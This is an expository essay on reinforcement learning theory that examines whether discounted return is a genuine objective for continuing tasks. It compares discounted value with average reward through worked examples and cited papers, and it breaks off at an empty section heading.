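# Is discounted return a genuine objective for continuing reinforcement learning tasks?

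## Continuing tasks and two ways to score a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number it receives after every action. Some agents have a job that never finishes. For these, researchers usually add up all the future rewards but shrink each one according to how far off it is, which is called discounting. Is maximising this discounted sum the agent's actual goal, or only a technique for getting it to learn? If it is the goal, the discount rate is part of the task and whoever sets the task has to choose it, but if it is a technique, the rate is a parameter of the algorithm and engineers may use whatever value works.

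*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the sharpest statement of the second view. Its test for a genuine objective is the ordinary mathematical definition of an optimisation problem, which requires a set of feasible solutions and a function that gives each solution a single real number for its quality. In reinforcement learning, the feasible solutions are policies, or rules for choosing actions. The dispute therefore depends on whether discounting gives every policy one number.

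### The model

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. The policies here are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time.

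We can illustrate most of the definitions with a small example. A controller cools a data centre and checks once a minute whether it is cool or hot. Under the controller's current policy, a cool data centre stays cool for the next minute with probability 0.9, and a hot one becomes cool with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 for a cool minute and 0 for a hot one.

This is a continuing task, because the interaction goes on forever and has no natural breaks. Naik and colleagues give the examples of controlling the temperature of a data centre, routing internet packets and managing warehouse inventory. An episodic task is divided into separate runs, each with a fresh start. Naik's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, uses chess as the typical episodic task, since a blunder loses the player one game and the next begins from the same opening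 position. In a continuing task, a Mars rover that cracks a sensor on a rock has to operate with the cracked sensor on every later trip. The distinction is not sharp in practice, and Naik and colleagues regard tasks with extremely long episodes as episodic in name only.

### Why the plain sum fails

In an episodic task, the natural score is the sum of the rewards from the first step to the last. A continuing task has no last step, so this sum usually has no finite value. A cooling policy that earns 1 a minute and a better one that earns 2 a minute both have infinite sums, so the sum can't rank the better policy higher. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, follow the rule that an infinite value cannot be compared with a finite value or with another infinite one. The sum can also fail to have a value without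 growing to infinity. If the rewards run +1, −1, +1, −1 indefinitely, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles.

Two obvious fixes are to discount later rewards so that the sum converges, and to divide the sum by the number of steps.

### Discounted value and average reward

The first repair needs a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value. The discounted value of policy π from state s is the expected sum

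Vγ(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards the agent collects when it starts in s and follows π. If no reward is larger than R in size, the sum cannot be larger than R/(1−γ). A steady reward of 1 has a discounted value of exactly 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The same quantity, 1/(1−γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to a discounted agent. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its face value at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99.

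The discounted sum of a steady reward is finite because the weights shrink geometrically. Under hyperbolic discounting, where the weight falls like 1/(1+kt) for some positive constant k, the weights add up to infinity, so the sum is again infinite.

The second repair gives the average reward, or gain:

g(π, s) = the limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r at step T−1 ].

Average reward gives every reward the same weight, regardless of when it arrives. But no finite stretch of rewards affects the final score, because its total is divided by T and shrinks to zero as T grows.

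The two scores can rank the same policies differently. Suppose a warehouse controller must sign one of two permanent supply contracts on its first day. Contract A pays 10 on signing and 1 on every later day. Contract B pays nothing on signing and 2 on every later day. The discounted value of signing A is 10 + γ/(1−γ), and that of signing B is 2γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, A is worth 19 and B is worth 18. At γ = 0.95, A is worth 29 and B is worth 38. The ranking switches at γ = 10/11, or about 0.91. The average reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, and B's would still be higher if A paid ten million on signing.

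This example doesn't show that either score is wrong. Someone who values tomorrow's money at nine tenths of today's should sign A, and Dewanto and Gallagher accordingly distinguish tasks with such a rate built in from tasks where the designer has added one for convenience. The warehouse example does show that the choice of γ can determine which policy ranks first, so if the discounted sum is the goal, it is odd to call γ a mere detail of the algorithm.

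### Where a policy spends its time

Average reward has a second formula, which explains why its advocates find it natural. Fix a policy and watch which states the agent visits. The stationary distribution d gives the long-run share of time in each state, and it satisfies

d(s′) = Σ d(s) · P(s′ | s),

where the sum runs over all states s and P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under the policy. If the agent's state follows d now, it follows d at the next step too. For the data centre, the minutes in which the hall turns hot must balance the minutes in which it recovers, so 0.1 · d(cool) = 0.5 · d(hot). The hall is therefore cool five sixths of the time. The average reward is the sum of d(s) times the expected reward in s, which here is simply 5/6.

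At γ = 0.9, the discounted value of the same policy is about 8.59 from the cool state and 7.03 from the hot one. Average reward gave this policy a single number, but discounting gives it one for each state, so a model with a million states would produce a million. Naik and colleagues require an objective to give each policy a single number. Because the discounted formula gives a list instead, comparing policies also requires a rule for comparing their lists.

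The average reward is the same whether the controller starts cool or hot. The bias of a state measures the effect of starting there. It is the expected total by which the rewards from that state exceed or fall short of the average. Starting cool, the controller collects about 0.28 more in total than it would at a constant 5/6 a minute, and starting hot, about 1.39 less. Naik describes the average as measuring the long-run rate of reward and the bias, which he calls the differential value, as measuring the short-run excess. In a periodic chain, which returns to its states only at regular intervals, the running total of the excess may keep oscillating, and the bias is then a limit of averages of that total.

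But a policy may not have a single average reward. Naik gives an example with two separate loops of states and a policy that takes the same action everywhere. An agent that starts in the left loop earns +1 a step forever, and one that starts in the right loop earns −1. The policy's average reward therefore depends on the starting state, just as a discounted value does. Theorists classify MDPs by where policies can end up. An MDP is unichain if every policy settles into a single set of recurring states, possibly after passing through transient states that it visits only finitely often. The data centre is unichain under the policy above, since the hall keeps moving between cool and hot wherever it begins. An MDP is multichain if some policy can settle into different sets depending on where it starts or on chance. The warehouse with its two permanent contracts is multichain, because a controller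 that signs A can never reach B.

Naik and colleagues assume that the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting state. This assumption is common, and their claim that average reward is a proper objective relies on it. Naik's thesis makes the assumption explicit for the policies it evaluates. When searching for a best policy, it instead assumes that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from any state, some policy can reach any other. The highest attainable average reward is then the same from every starting state, although a bad policy may still get stuck in a subset of the states.

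### When the agent can store every policy

If the agent keeps a separate entry for each state, the case that researchers call tabular, the list of discounted values causes no difficulty. For any fixed γ, some policy π* satisfies

Vγ(π*, s) ≥ Vγ(π, s) for every state s and every policy π.

A single policy has the highest discounted value in every state. Naik and colleagues credit the proof to Bellman and Dreyfus in 1959. The rest of the dispute depends on this result and the conditions under which it holds.

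Suppose policy π₁ has the higher discounted value in some states and π₂ in others. A combined policy can act like π₁ where π₁ has the higher value and like π₂ everywhere else. Let W(s) be the larger of the two values in state s. Where π₁ has the higher value, the combined policy takes the same step as π₁, and W in the next state is at least π₁'s value there. The expected reward from that step plus the discounted W of the next state is therefore at least Vγ(π₁, s), which equals W(s). The same argument applies to π₂ in the other states. Repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of steps. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the final W term toward zero, leaving only the combined policy's own value. That value is therefore at least as high as the values of both π₁ and π₂ in every state.

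A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Combining them one after another produces a policy whose value in every state is at least as high as under any of the others. Randomising between actions cannot improve on it, because an average of several values never exceeds the largest of them.

The argument repeatedly assumes that the agent can take its action in one state from π₁ and its action in another from π₂, and still have a policy it can carry out. This is always possible with a table that has one entry per state, but large problems have too many states for a table. A warehouse with 50 products and 0 to 99 units of each has 10 to the power 100 possible stock levels. The agent must then use function approximation, which means computing its values or its policy from a limited set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and it may be unable to represent the mixture.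 Poor information has the same effect. If a controller's only thermometer reads the mean temperature of two halls, it has to choose the same fan settings when the left hall is hot as when the right one is, even if different settings would be much better.

A policy is representable if the agent's parameters or memory can express it. Under function approximation, usually only a small fraction of policies are representable, π* is usually not among them, and a combination of two representable policies may not be representable. Naik and colleagues base their argument on these limits and conclude that "best representable policy" often has no meaning under discounting.

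### How the dispute arose

Both scores are older than reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman studied discounted sums in the 1950s, and Ronald Howard studied average reward in 1960, when he also introduced policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, considered a system that someone inspects once a day and that yields income for each action. He credited Howard with solving the discounted problem and called the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult". He treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted problems as the discount factor goes to one, and looked for policies that stay optimal for every discount factor close enough to one.

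Operations researchers went on using both criteria, while reinforcement learning researchers largely settled on the discounted sum, which Dewanto and Gallagher call the most popular criterion in the field. Naik suggests this is because discounting also works for episodic tasks, which most of the field's researchers study. If he is right, the popularity of discounting is only weak evidence that it suits continuing tasks.

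Schwartz (1993) challenged discounting early on from inside the field. In *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, he asked of discounting, "Is it out of desire or necessity?" He answered that it was not desire, and set out to show that it was not necessity either. His algorithm, R-learning, is modeled on Q-learning, a popular method that estimates the discounted value of each action in each state, but it aims to maximize undiscounted reward. Schwartz reported that in initial experiments R-learning greatly improved on Q-learning in some simple cases.

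The argument then moved from saying that discounting is unnecessary to saying that it fails to define the problem. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argued this in section 10.4 of their 2018 textbook, which Naik and colleagues cite when they call γ a tuning parameter with no effect on the objective. Sutton is also an author of the 2019 paper and supervised Naik's thesis, so the three works represent one school's view more than three independent judgments. The 2019 paper, written for a workshop, claimed that discounted reinforcement learning "is not an optimization problem" and urged researchers to maximise average reward instead.

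## Why discounting may leave no best policy when the agent cannot represent them all

Naik and colleagues accept that anyone can compute a discounted sum. Their complaint is about the usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy, and the argument has five steps:

1. Discounting gives each policy a list of values, one per state. A policy is optimal if its value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state.
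2. This definition leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because one has the higher value in some states and the other has it elsewhere.
3. If the agent has a table with an entry for every state, the unranked pairs do no harm, because one policy, π*, has the highest value everywhere.
4. An agent that uses function approximation usually cannot represent π*, and among the policies it can represent there may be none with the highest value everywhere.
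5. Such an agent has to look for the best representable policy, and by the definition above there may be no such thing.

"Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem" concludes that the usual discounted formulation does not maximise any objective function over a set of policies, and that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in continuing tasks.

The requirement to do best in every state is standard. Dewanto and Gallagher state it for any score that depends on the starting state, so it also applies to average reward when the average differs between starting states. But they state it for the full set of stationary policies, which always includes π*, while Naik and colleagues apply it to a smaller set, which may contain no policy that meets it.

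One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. This ranking is a partial order, so it can leave some pairs of policies unranked. In the guest lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) explains that an agent using a table can improve any policy step by step until it reaches the optimal policy, π*, without having to choose between unranked policies. The policy improvement theorem guarantees this, but the theorem does not hold under function approximation.

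### Two states that look the same

Suppose a plant alternates between two states, A and B, whatever its controller does. The controller has no memory, and its sensors give the same reading in both states, so it must choose its actions with the same probabilities in A as in B. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, while action 2 gives 0 in A and 1.5 in B. The discount factor is 0.5.

A controller that always takes action 1 and starts in A receives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with a discounted sum of 1 + 0.5² + 0.5⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3. If it starts in B, the same rewards arrive one step later, so the sum is half as large, 2/3. A controller that always takes action 2 gets 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2 from B and half of that, 1, from A. So "always 1" is better from A, and "always 2" is better from B.

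Randomising does not settle the matter. If the controller takes action 1 with probability p, its expected reward is p in A and 1.5(1 − p) in B, and the two values are

V(A) = [ p + 0.5 · 1.5(1 − p) ] / 0.75 = 1 + p/3

V(B) = [ 1.5(1 − p) + 0.5p ] / 0.75 = 2 − 4p/3.

Raising p always raises the value from A and lowers the value from B. The order therefore leaves every pair of different mixtures unranked.

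| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Each action half the time | 7/6 | 4/3 |
| Always action 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Action 1 in A, action 2 in B (not representable) | 7/3 | 8/3 |

The last row is π*, which combines "always 1" in A with "always 2" in B. This controller can't carry it out, because it can't tell the states apart.

Asking only for an undominated policy doesn't narrow the choice here, because every representable policy is undominated. The controller could use any of them and still meet the requirement. In many other problems with several goals, scores are also lists, but the undominated policies form a set of reasonable compromises.

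The conflict depends on the discount factor. Repeating the calculation for a general γ shows that the value from A rises with p only when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.9, "always 2" is worth about 7.1 from A and 7.9 from B, while "always 1" is worth about 5.3 and 4.7. "Always 2" also dominates every other mixture, so the controller has a best representable policy at γ = 0.9, although it has none in the same plant at γ = 0.5.

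Raising γ does not always remove the conflict, though. If action 2 gives a reward of 1 in B instead of 1.5, "always 1" and "always 2" become mirror images, and the conflict remains for every γ below 1. Under average reward, every mixture in this variant is equally good, with a score of 1/2.

A restricted set of policies does not always contain one that is best in every state, so "the best representable policy" is not always meaningful under the usual definition. Because some restricted sets do contain such a policy, this does not show that discounting and function approximation are incompatible in every continuing task.

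### Examples from hidden states

Examples of this kind appeared 25 years before the 2019 paper. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied problems in which the agent cannot see the state of an underlying MDP. The agent receives only an observation that depends on the current state, and chooses its action from the latest observation alone. In their counterexamples, each observation is a label shared by a group of states. The results also apply to a function approximator that gives several states the same features.

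Their simplest example shows how much the restriction can reduce an agent's return. Two hidden states produce the same observation, but the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the system where it is. An agent that could see the state would receive R at every step, for a discounted value of R/(1 − γ). An agent that always takes the same action receives, at best, R once and then −R at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first agent's value is 10 and the second's is at best −8. Since R can be any size, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can lower the value by an arbitrarily large amount.

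Tossing a coin at every step earns 0 on average, which is much better than −8. With a full table, randomising never beats the best deterministic policy, but here it does. A fair account of what a restricted agent can achieve must therefore include random policies, so it matters that no mixture is best in the A and B example.

Two further examples concern the definition of optimality. Each has four states, two of which look the same to the agent, and only one real decision. In the first example, the agent makes this decision in a state that it can identify. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the average value of the states that produce it, weighted by how often each is the true state. Making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, so no policy is best for all observations at once. In the second example, the agent makes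 its decision in the two states that look the same. One of these states has its highest value when the agent always takes the first action, and the other when it always takes the second, so no policy is best for every underlying state.

Singh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that changing the policy changes both the value of each state and how often each state lies behind each observation, so a gain at one observation can cause a loss at another. The A and B example shows that states can conflict even when the second effect is absent. The plant spends half its time in each state under every policy, and the conflict arises only because the controller has to treat both states alike.

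They concluded, as Naik and colleagues later would, that researchers should use average reward for problems with hidden state. They also conceded that their definition of an optimal policy was "somewhat arbitrary", because only the need to save computation justified considering stationary policies alone. That concession applies to both papers. In the coin-tossing example, an agent that alternates its two actions loses R at most once and earns R at all other steps. The best representable policy always depends on which policies someone chose to allow, and an agent with a little more memory can represent a different set.

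More memory can reduce the conflict without removing it. Suppose the controller in the A and B example stores its last action and the reward that followed. After one step, this memory identifies the current state, so the controller can act perfectly from then on and only its first action is a guess. If it guesses action 1, its value is 7/3 from A and 7/6 from B. If it guesses action 2, its value is 4/3 from A and 8/3 from B. Neither policy dominates the other. This is true at every discount factor, because a wrong guess always loses the reward for that step and doesn't affect later rewards.

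### Which part of discounting fails

All these examples count against requiring a policy to be best from every state, not against discounted sums in general. If the plant always starts in A, each policy has a single discounted value, 1 + p/3, and "always 1" has the highest. If it always starts in B, "always 2" is best. Both are ordinary optimisation problems by Naik and colleagues' test, with a discount factor of 0.5. A weighted average of the values from different states would also give each policy a single number.

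The title of the 2019 paper is therefore stronger than its argument supports, although the text limits the claim to the usual formulation. In his lecture, Naik makes the narrower claim that the standard discounted criterion does not rank policies, then asks whether turning the list of values into one number would fix this. Under that wording, the disagreement is about which number to use and whether γ still matters after that choice.

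The narrower claim still matters in practice. An engineer who says that an agent "maximises discounted reward with γ = 0.5" has not specified what the agent should do in the A and B plant. The engineer also has to give a starting state, or some other way of weighing A against B. With a table this is unnecessary, because π* is best under every weighting, but under function approximation the weighting can change which policy is best.

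### A complete ranking may still have no top

Naik and colleagues also claim that average reward always has an optimal representable policy, even under function approximation. If every policy has a single average reward, any two policies can be ranked by it. But a complete ranking can have no top member, just as there is no largest number below 1.

Many agents choose actions with a softmax rule, which turns finite parameters into probabilities that are never exactly 0 or 1. In a task with one state and two actions, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, an agent with a single parameter θ takes the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). This is about 0.88 at θ = 2, 0.993 at θ = 5 and 0.99995 at θ = 10. The average reward equals this probability, and the discounted value is the same probability divided by 1 − γ. Both keep rising as θ grows but never reach their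 limits, so no policy the agent can represent is optimal under either objective.

If a single number ranks every policy in a finite set, the set has a best policy. Singh and colleagues observed that, with enough computation, one can pick the policy with the highest average reward from any finite set with any desired confidence. They added that allowing random policies makes the set infinite. Under a partial order, even a set of two policies may have no best member, as with "always 1" and "always 2" at γ = 0.5.

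A standard theorem guarantees that an infinite set of policies contains a best one if the set is closed and bounded and the score changes continuously with the policy. In a finite MDP the discounted value always changes continuously, but other scores, such as undiscounted total reward, may jump. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an example in which the agent does best by staying in its state forever, for a total reward of 0. If it has any fixed chance of leaving on each step, it eventually leaves, and the total is −1. A softmax agent always has some chance of leaving, so its total is −1 at every setting of its parameters. With discounting, the value instead approaches 0 as the chance of leaving shrinks. If the penalty falls on the step when the agent leaves, then at γ = 0.9 a 1% chance of leaving per step gives a discounted value of about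 −0.09, and a 0.1% chance gives about −0.01.

So a complete ranking of policies does not guarantee that a best one exists. Nor is it necessary, since in the tabular case π* is best even though some other policies cannot be compared with each other. Lacking a maximum is a much milder problem than the conflict between states in the A and B example. A softmax agent with no best policy can still improve and get arbitrarily close to the limit. The controller in the A and B example has no way to improve at γ = 0.5, because every change that raises its value from one state lowers it from the other.

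### How recent papers use the claim

Researchers now cite the argument as a settled result. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues design agents that satisfy formal rules about endless behaviour. They cite the 2019 paper to say that discounting is incompatible with function approximation, and add that often no representable policy is clearly superior to all the others. "Often" is fair, though they offer no new argument or count of cases to support it. Their model has finitely many states, so a table with an entry for every state could represent a discounted-optimal policy. In that setting, their case for average reward must depend on their other reasons, such as the mismatch between discounting and rules about the long run.

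In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulates two firms that set prices with neural networks that learn to maximise average profit, and some pairs learn to keep prices high. Frick cites Naik and colleagues for the claim that maximising discounted profit is not a well-defined problem under function approximation. Possnig had shown that certain learning algorithms converge to collusion, but Frick uses this claim to criticise Possnig's discounted problem as ill-posed in continuous state spaces.

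The citation does not give this criticism enough support. A best policy may not exist when the agent can represent only some policies and the definition still requires the highest value in every state. A continuous range of prices does not by itself cause this problem. Frick introduces the discounted objective as a single expected sum of profits, which gives one number per policy once the starting prices are fixed. He then adds a separate requirement that the best strategy maximise value in all states. Later he uses discounted profit to compare the ways a firm might undercut its rival's learned price, and it ranks them without difficulty.

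## Turning discounted values into a single score by weighting states

The usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy asks for the highest value in every state, and a restricted agent may have no policy that manages this. The obvious repair is to drop that requirement and average the values. Give each state s a weight w(s), with the weights adding up to 1, and score a policy by

J(π) = Σ w(s) · Vγ(π, s).

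J gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be ranked. Naik and colleagues call this kind of average a natural objective function, and much of their case against discounting depends on their claims about the weights.

People also want a single score for reasons unrelated to function approximation. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) asked whether an optimal policy that takes a lot of computation performs detectably better in simulation than rules of thumb that take little. Comparing the policies state by state would have required a statistical test for each state, and the result would have been unclear if only some tests found a difference. Solms argues that whoever pays for a system cares about its overall performance.

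The choice of weights can change which policy scores higher. In the plant that alternates between states A and B, with a controller that cannot tell them apart and γ = 0.5, "always 1" is worth 4/3 from A and 2/3 from B, while "always 2" is worth 1 from A and 2 from B. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, "always 1" scores 2/3 + 2w/3 and "always 2" scores 2 − w. "Always 2" therefore scores higher when w is below 0.8, and "always 1" scores higher when w is above 0.8.

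| Weight on A | Weight on B | "Always 1" | "Always 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |

So someone has to say where the weights come from.

### Weights from the policy's own stationary distribution

Naik and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the share of time the agent spends there under the policy (the policy's stationary distribution d), because the score then reflects the states the agent will experience. With these weights, the discount factor does not affect the ranking of policies.

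The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the expected reward now and the discounted value of the next state. Writing V(s) for Vγ(π, s) and r(s) for the policy's expected reward in s,

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Multiply both sides by d(s) and add up over all states s:

Σ d(s) V(s) = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ Σ d(s) P(s′ | s) V(s′).

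The first term on the right is the average reward g. In the double sum, add over s first. Because d is stationary, Σ d(s) P(s′ | s) = d(s′), so the double sum is just Σ d(s′) V(s′). That is the left-hand side again under another letter. Call it X, and the equation becomes

X = g + γX, so X = g/(1 − γ).

For any given γ, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by X gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this identity to the 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan.

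The A and B plant spends half its time in each state, so the scores in the third row of the table are 1 for "always 1" and 1.5 for "always 2". Multiplying them by 1 − γ = 0.5 gives the average rewards, 0.5 and 0.75. The plant alternates between A and B, so its state probabilities never converge, but the proof only requires that the weights stay the same after each step. For the data centre at γ = 0.9, the score is (5/6 × 8.59) + (1/6 × 7.03) = 8.33, which is ten times the average reward of 5/6.

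The cancellation is easier to see if we follow one reward through a long run. Suppose we compute the discounted sum of future rewards from every step, then average these sums at the end. The reward at step 1,000 counts in full in the sum that starts at step 1,000, is multiplied by γ in the sum that starts at step 999, by γ² in the one before, and so on. These weights add up to almost exactly 1/(1 − γ), and the same is true for every other reward except the first few. The average therefore weights those rewards almost equally, even though each sum gives more weight to the rewards closest to its start.

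The weights don't have to be powers of γ. If the first state follows d, so does every later state, and the expected reward is g at every step, so the score is g times the sum of the weights. Counting the next ten rewards in full and ignoring the rest gives 10g. Weighting the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/6, the third by 1/12 and the t-th by 1/(t(t + 1)) gives g, because these weights add up to 1. Naik and colleagues note that the result holds for any discounting scheme whose weights depend only on time and have a finite sum. It doesn't cover hyperbolic discounting, whose weights have an infinite sum.

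However, the weights d depend on the policy, which has an odd consequence. Suppose a delivery van at its depot can either do a local job, which pays 1 and leaves it at the depot, or drive to a farm, which pays nothing. From the farm, its only option is to return to the depot with a load, which pays 3. Let γ = 0.4.

| Policy at the depot | Value from depot | Value from farm | Share of time at farm | Score with own weights |
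|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always do local jobs | 1.67 | 3.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Always drive to the farm | 1.43 | 3.57 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

Local jobs have the higher discounted value from both states, yet driving to the farm has the higher score. Driving scores higher because it puts the van at the farm half the time, and the farm has a high value under either policy. Solms gives a three-state example of the same reversal, with costs in place of rewards, but assumes the values and the time shares. The van example shows that the reversal occurs in an actual MDP.

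If one policy is at least as good as another in every state, it also scores at least as high under any fixed weighting of the states. Weighting by d can reverse that ranking, so it does more than trade off gains in some states against losses in others. The identity is correct, and it shows that average reward can be written in terms of discounted values with any γ. But it gives someone who cares about discounted value no reason to prefer average reward. That person would send the van on local jobs and would reject a weighting under which another policy scored higher.

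### The start-state objective

The definition of an MDP that Naik and colleagues use already contains a fixed set of weights: the distribution μ over starting states. The start-state objective is the discounted value averaged over it,

J(π) = Σ μ(s) · Vγ(π, s).

Once the task specifies μ and γ, maximising this weighted score passes Naik and colleagues' test for an optimisation problem, as the A and B plant did when it always started in A. This holds with or without function approximation.

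Dewanto and Gallagher give the start-state score as the stated objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its score, so nobody invented this objective to escape the criticism. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, measure performance by the same quantity multiplied by 1 − γ. The start-state score also gives a single number in cases where average reward does not, such as Naik's example with two separate loops that give rewards of +1 and −1 a step. At γ = 0.9, the score is 10 times the chance of starting in the +1 loop minus 10 times the chance of starting in the −1 loop.

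Naik and colleagues argue that the start-state objective is a bad choice for a continuing task because it gives "undue importance" to the early part of the agent's life. They find it nonsensical to ask for short-term reward in the starting states, since the agent may never see those states again and may spend most of its life in states quite unlike them.

The early part can be very short. If a data-centre controller acts once a minute and γ = 0.99, the first 100 minutes carry 63% of the total weight. Everything after the first eight hours carries 0.8%, even if the controller runs for twenty years.

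This can lead a restricted agent to a strange choice. Suppose a plant spends its first minute in a commissioning state that never recurs, and its controller gets the same reading then as in normal operation. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 during commissioning and nothing afterwards. Action 2 gives nothing during commissioning and 0.1 a minute afterwards. At γ = 0.9, "always 1" scores 1 from the start and "always 2" scores 0.9. The start-state objective therefore ranks "always 1" higher, even though it produces no reward after the first minute.

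With a full table, the controller takes action 1 during commissioning and action 2 afterwards, for a score of 1.9, and the weight on the first minute does not make its later choices worse. In general, π* has the highest value from every state the agent will ever reach, so weighting the early states heavily does not make it neglect the later ones in discounted terms. The objection applies when the agent must use one compromise for its whole life, which is the case Naik and colleagues have in mind.

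Even then, they object to which policy the objective ranks highest. They do not show that no policy ranks highest, or that the objective fails to rank some pair of policies. In the commissioning example, 1 is greater than 0.9 and the ranking is complete. As with the warehouse contracts, whether the ranking is sensible depends on where γ comes from. The criticism is sound if an engineer picked 0.9 only because the learning algorithm was stable at that value, but not if the plant's owner discounts income at that rate.

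Naik and colleagues say that discounting is hard to build into a "meaningful" objective function. The remaining dispute is whether people with continuing tasks want to maximise the start-state objective.

### Discounting as average reward with restarts

Despite this dispute, the start-state objective is closely related to average reward. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it equals the average reward of a modified task with the same states, actions and rewards. After each step of the modified task, the agent has probability 1 − γ of restarting from a state drawn from μ, and otherwise continues as before.

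To see why, divide the modified task into runs between restarts. The agent always collects the first reward of a run. It collects the second only if no restart has happened after the first step, which has probability γ, and the reward t steps into the run with probability γ to the power t. The expected total reward of a run is therefore

E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + … = J(π).

A run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, because each step ends it with probability 1 − γ. The long-run reward per step is the expected reward of a run divided by its expected length:

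J(π) ÷ 1/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ) J(π).

Dai and Gluzman prove the same thing from the shares of time. Define the discounted share of state s as

dγ(s) = (1 − γ) · [ Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + … ].

Moving one step ahead in the original task and multiplying by γ turns each term into the next one, so it reproduces the whole series apart from its first term, (1 − γ)μ(s). A restart supplies exactly that missing term. In symbols,

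γ Σ dγ(s) P(s′ | s) + (1 − γ) μ(s′) = dγ(s′),

which says that dγ is the stationary distribution of the task with restarts.

We can check this for "always 1" in the A and B plant, started in A with γ = 0.5. From A, the plant moves to B half the time and restarts in A the other half. From B, it goes to A whether it continues or restarts. It therefore spends half as much time in B as in A, or 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. "Always 1" earns 1 in A and nothing in B, so it averages 2/3. Its discounted value from A is 4/3, and half of that is also 2/3. "Always 2" averages 1.5 · 1/3 = 1/2, which is half its discounted value of 1 from A.

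This also explains why the start-state objective and ordinary average reward choose differently. The restarts all lead to A, so the modified plant spends twice as long in A as in B, and the action rewarded in A is better. The real plant splits its time equally between the two states, so "always 2" has the higher average reward, 0.75 compared with 0.5.

Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) use the equivalence in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, which studies planning when an agent can see in advance which states its next few actions would lead to. They first show that when the agent sees two or more steps ahead, it is computationally hard to determine whether some policy reaches a given discounted score. They then add random restarts to the task. A policy reaches a discounted score of θ in the original task exactly when its average reward in the restarting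 task reaches (1 − γ)θ, so the average-reward problem must be hard too.

The equivalence makes the start-state objective a case of average reward, so it is hard to accept average reward as a proper objective and reject the start-state objective. Average reward assumes that each policy settles into a single set of recurring states and so has one average reward. The restarting task satisfies this assumption even if the original MDP is multichain, because every policy keeps returning to the same starting distribution.

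But the equivalence also makes Naik and colleagues' objection more concrete. An engineer who sets γ = 0.99 for a plant that never restarts is choosing the best controller for a plant that restarts every 100 minutes on average. If the real plant might shut down at random, that could be a fair model. Otherwise, a restricted controller gives up real performance to do well after restarts that never happen.

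Restarts do have mathematical advantages. Dai and Gluzman note that the transition matrix with restarts is known as the Google matrix, after the search engine's method of ranking pages by modeling a reader who follows links but sometimes jumps to a random page. Restarts make the influence of past states fade faster. The original A and B plant alternates forever, but with restarts the gap between the probability of being in A and 2/3 halves at every step. Dai and Gluzman use this structure to bound how much a change of policy can improve the discounted score. Earlier bounds contained a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and became useless as γ approached one, whereas theirs becomes a bound on the difference in average reward.

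In a real continuing task, though, the agent usually cannot restart itself. If its starting state never recurs, the agent sees only one sample of the discounted sum that the start-state objective averages. *A Tale of Sampling and Estimation in Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how to estimate averages under the discounted distribution by running a process and resetting it according to a chosen rule. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but a Mars rover cannot return to its landing site with an undamaged sensor and repeat its first week.

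### Other fixed weights

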